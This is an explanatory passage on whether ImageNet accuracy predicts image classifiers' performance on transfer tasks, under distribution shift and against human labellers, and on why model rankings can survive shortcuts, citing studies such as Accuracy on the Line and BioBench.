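On four of the six tasks, networks that scored higher on ImageNet did hardly any better. For the satellite images, this is partly because every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%, which left little to gain. The eye-disease task had more room for improvement, since the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, while the best of Fang and colleagues' improved networks reached 0.896. Altering the training images and adding more of them helped, but switching to a network design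 that scored higher on ImageNet did not.

The weak correlations don't seem to result from a narrow range of ImageNet scores, which can make correlations look weak. Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered a similar range, and Fang and colleagues reproduced the strong correlation for CIFAR-10 with their own procedure. Visual similarity to ImageNet doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because microscope images benefited more than ordinary photographs of leaves.

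For every practical task except satellite images, a network's average score on the other five helped to predict its score on that task, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. Several of these tasks seem to have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly generated convolutional designs from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but tended to do badly on one called Powerline. Random designs are a harder test than famous ones because nobody had selected them for being useful. Fang and colleagues report that the study's correlations were higher when the networks had first been trained on ImageNet.

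### Accuracy under distribution shift

Models can keep their ranking on a new test set even as their accuracy falls. ImageNet models lose 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, whose makers followed ImageNet's original procedure, and 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) recreated ImageNet by searching LAION's captions for ImageNet's class names, and ImageNet models were much less accurate on the recreated version. Images within an ImageNet class resemble each other far more than those within a recreated class, so a model can succeed on ImageNet while recognizing a narrower range of each object's appearances.

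The losses nevertheless follow a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on pictures like its training data against its accuracy on pictures that differed from that data. After they rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

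| Training data | Different pictures | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 |

On CIFAR-10, even simple methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line. Training longer or on more pictures of the same kind only moved a model along it.

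This makes a model's accuracy on the new pictures predictable only after researchers have tested several models on them to find the line. An ImageNet score of 80% alone does not show whether accuracy will fall by 11 points or 45.

### Reading an effective robustness plot

Since better models usually do better on both sets of pictures, a high score on the new pictures may reflect nothing more than high accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ the line through ordinary models. The effective robustness of model $f$ is

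$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

On the plot, this is the model's height above the line. As an example, take three imaginary models and the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, $\text{acc}_2 = 1.11\,\text{acc}_1 - 20.2$. (Taori and colleagues rescale the axes first, which makes little difference over such a short range.)

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
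|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| B | 82.0% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 |
| C | 76.0% | 67.2% | 64.2% | 3.0 |

Model B scores 6.6 points higher than A on the new pictures, as its ImageNet score predicts. Model C scores three points higher than its ImageNet score predicts, but B is still the better choice for somebody who wants the new pictures labelled correctly. A would need to score 76% on the new pictures to lose no accuracy, which would mean an effective robustness of 11.8 points.

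Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Almost none of the techniques meant to make models more robust gave them any effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on new photographs than their original ImageNet scores would predict. The main exception was training on much more data, but its gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. The best of the highly accurate models scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, and one network trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below its own.

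A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. On similar-looking frames from videos, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the hardest frames, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

### When the line disappears or slopes down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue samples from breast cancer patients, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and accuracy on the familiar images was a poor predictor of accuracy on the new ones.

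A model that scores higher on a benchmark sometimes does worse on different pictures. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where high accuracy on different pictures required giving up some accuracy on familiar ones. The same is true of the imaginary ships and trucks, where the background rule is more accurate than the shape rule on the benchmark but less accurate on random backgrounds. Teney and colleagues point out that in such cases, researchers who choose models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the models that do best on different pictures, and won't notice the inverse relation.

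Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that when data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on the dataset can have lower accuracy elsewhere. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using the irrelevant features, which make it less accurate on other data. ImageNet has many wrong labels and shortcuts, yet models that score higher on it also tend to score higher on ImageNet-V2, so this combination doesn't always cause a reversal.

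### Models trained on captioned web pictures

CLIP and its successors learn from huge collections of captioned web pictures, which has made ImageNet scores harder to interpret. The line in an effective robustness plot is fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, which can exploit the dataset's regularities on the original test set. A model that never trained on ImageNet doesn't have that advantage, so it may be above the line partly because its ImageNet score understates its ability.

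Fang and colleagues retrained CLIP models on their six practical tasks, and one of the larger versions beat every ImageNet network on four of them. When they compared networks of the same design, CLIP's training data improved results on the wildlife camera, protein and cassava leaf tasks, but not consistently on the other three.

It is less clear how well these models handle unfamiliar pictures. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the standard tests have become too easy for models of this size, possibly because the training data already contained similar pictures. Moritz Hardt warns in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that if nobody knows what the models were trained on, a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

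*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 recent models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in their average scores. The table shows four of the models. All scores except ImageNet accuracy give rare and common classes equal weight.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average of the nine tasks | Beluga whales |
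|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9% | 43.5 | 3.6 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7% | 41.7 | 4.5 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0% | 41.7 | 3.0 |
| V-JEPA | 49.0% | 22.9 | 9.2 |

SigLIP 2 came first on both ImageNet and the ecology average, so the ImageNet ranking has some predictive value here. But BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, matched DINOv2 on ecology despite scoring nearly seven points lower on ImageNet. V-JEPA did best of these models on the whale task despite scoring only 49% on ImageNet, though a specialised system does better, at 66.5.

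Stevens reports that in about 30% of pairs of models scoring above 75% on ImageNet, the model with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench. This figure is probably too low, because it comes from applying the formula $\frac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$ to Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, when the formula is correct for Kendall's tau. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Stevens's Spearman correlation of 0.42 implies about 36%.

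ImageNot and BioBench don't contradict each other, because they compare different things. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same data, while Stevens compared public models that had been trained on different data and kept them fixed. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that ImageNet rankings are unreliable for fixed public models.

### Who was the human in "human-level"?

The 5.1% human error rate that companies' systems beat in 2015 came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators learn many of the 1,000 classes and then give five guesses per picture, like the competing systems. One annotator labelled 1,500 test pictures and had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same pictures. The other labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%.

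The person's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 pictures, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points, and Microsoft's 2015 result was only 0.16 points lower. The person and the network also made rather different mistakes. Of the 148 pictures that at least one of them got wrong, both got only 30 wrong.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them spent months reviewing the answers that 72 models gave for some 40,000 pictures and deciding which were acceptable, so that a correct answer would count even if it wasn't the official label. Five of the researchers then trained on other ImageNet pictures, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge before labelling 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2.

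| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model (trained on a billion Instagram pictures) | 95.5% | 89.6% |

The best model was about as accurate as the people on the original pictures, but it lost 5.9 points on the new ones. None of the five people lost more than a point. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, while the best model scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds.

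Three of the five participants had seen the test pictures while preparing the labels, though they then took a six-month break. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, because the most accurate participant was one of the two who had not seen the pictures. All five were unusually well-practiced researchers, so the comparison applies to trained people, not the general public.

Models have since matched human accuracy on the original pictures, but Vasudevan and colleagues found that many of ViT-3B's mistakes would be obvious to a person. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of human-like recognition. Stronger evidence would be similar mistakes and a similar ability to cope with new pictures, and the models fell short on both in Shankar and colleagues' tests.

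### Which assumptions ImageNet meets

Freiesleben and Zezulka's assumptions belong to three steps of reasoning, which they call generalization (to more pictures of the same kind), extrapolation (to other benchmarks) and conceptualization (to image classification itself). Each step has its own conditions and depends on the steps before it.

| Step | Conditions | How ImageNet does |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The test pictures are independent of the model, are a random sample from one distribution, and are numerous enough | Reuse breaks independence, though apparently with little harm. Nobody can test the random sampling directly. The test set is large enough. |
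| Extrapolation | Results are similar on related tasks and data, and are informative about other scoring rules | Accuracy fails the first condition. Rankings do much better on both. |
| Conceptualization | The task captures what image classification is, the pictures represent the classes, and the scoring rule reflects performance | Partly met. The classes are varied but skewed, and many pictures have several valid labels but only one official one. |

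This is why Freiesleben and Zezulka trust ImageNet's rankings more than its error rates. But their evidence for the rankings, including Kornblith and colleagues' study and ImageNot, comes from web photographs. Fang and colleagues' results suggest limiting the conclusion to such photographs, or to large differences between models.

A high score alone doesn't show that a model recognizes objects as people do. In discussing language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a claim about a hidden ability requires a theory of that ability and test items that represent what the theory predicts. For vision, such items would include silhouettes and objects on misleading backgrounds, where a person and a model relying on a shortcut give different answers. ImageNet's makers didn't set out to collect such images.

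### Why rankings survive shortcuts

None of the conditions for a stable ranking requires the models to recognise objects in the intended way. Suppose model $i$ has accuracy $a_i$ on the benchmark and relies on a shortcut to a degree $u_i$, and that new pictures break the shortcut often enough to cost it $\lambda u_i$ points. If A leads B on the benchmark, it stays ahead as long as

$$a_A - a_B > \lambda\,(u_A - u_B)$$

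A stays ahead of B if the shortcut still works on the new pictures ($\lambda = 0$) or if both models rely on it equally. The order changes only if A relies on the shortcut so much more than B that the difference outweighs A's lead.

ImageNet accuracy only partly predicts how well a network handles unusual backgrounds. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy had a smaller background gap than the one with the lowest, so misleading backgrounds would increase its lead. But the gaps of ResNet-50 and a network with almost the same ImageNet accuracy differed by about six points, so their accuracy could differ by that much on pictures with unusual backgrounds.

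Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes and looked for the combination of object and background classes that caused the most errors. On photographs not used in earlier tests, the hardest combination lowered accuracy by 7.1 points compared with random combinations. The drop was about the same for 15 classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Shared shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would backgrounds that hide certain objects well, which would make the images hard for people too.

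ImageNot preserves the ranking for a different reason. The networks were trained on ImageNot itself, so any shortcuts they learned also worked on its test pictures. The designs that learned the most from ImageNet's patterns also learned the most from ImageNot's, whether or not those patterns were part of the objects. The result is good evidence that some designs learn better than others from web photographs, but it doesn't test whether they avoid shortcuts.

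Many of the straight lines may have a similar explanation. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that they appear because the new test sets don't change the shortcuts in ways that would lower the models' accuracy. In the formula, this means $\lambda$ is close to zero. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a rising line for a whole test set can hide groups of pictures for which the relation doesn't hold. They searched widely used test sets and found such groups. A search through thousands of pictures will find some by luck, but the pictures in these groups also had a recognisable subject in common, which is less likely to happen by luck.
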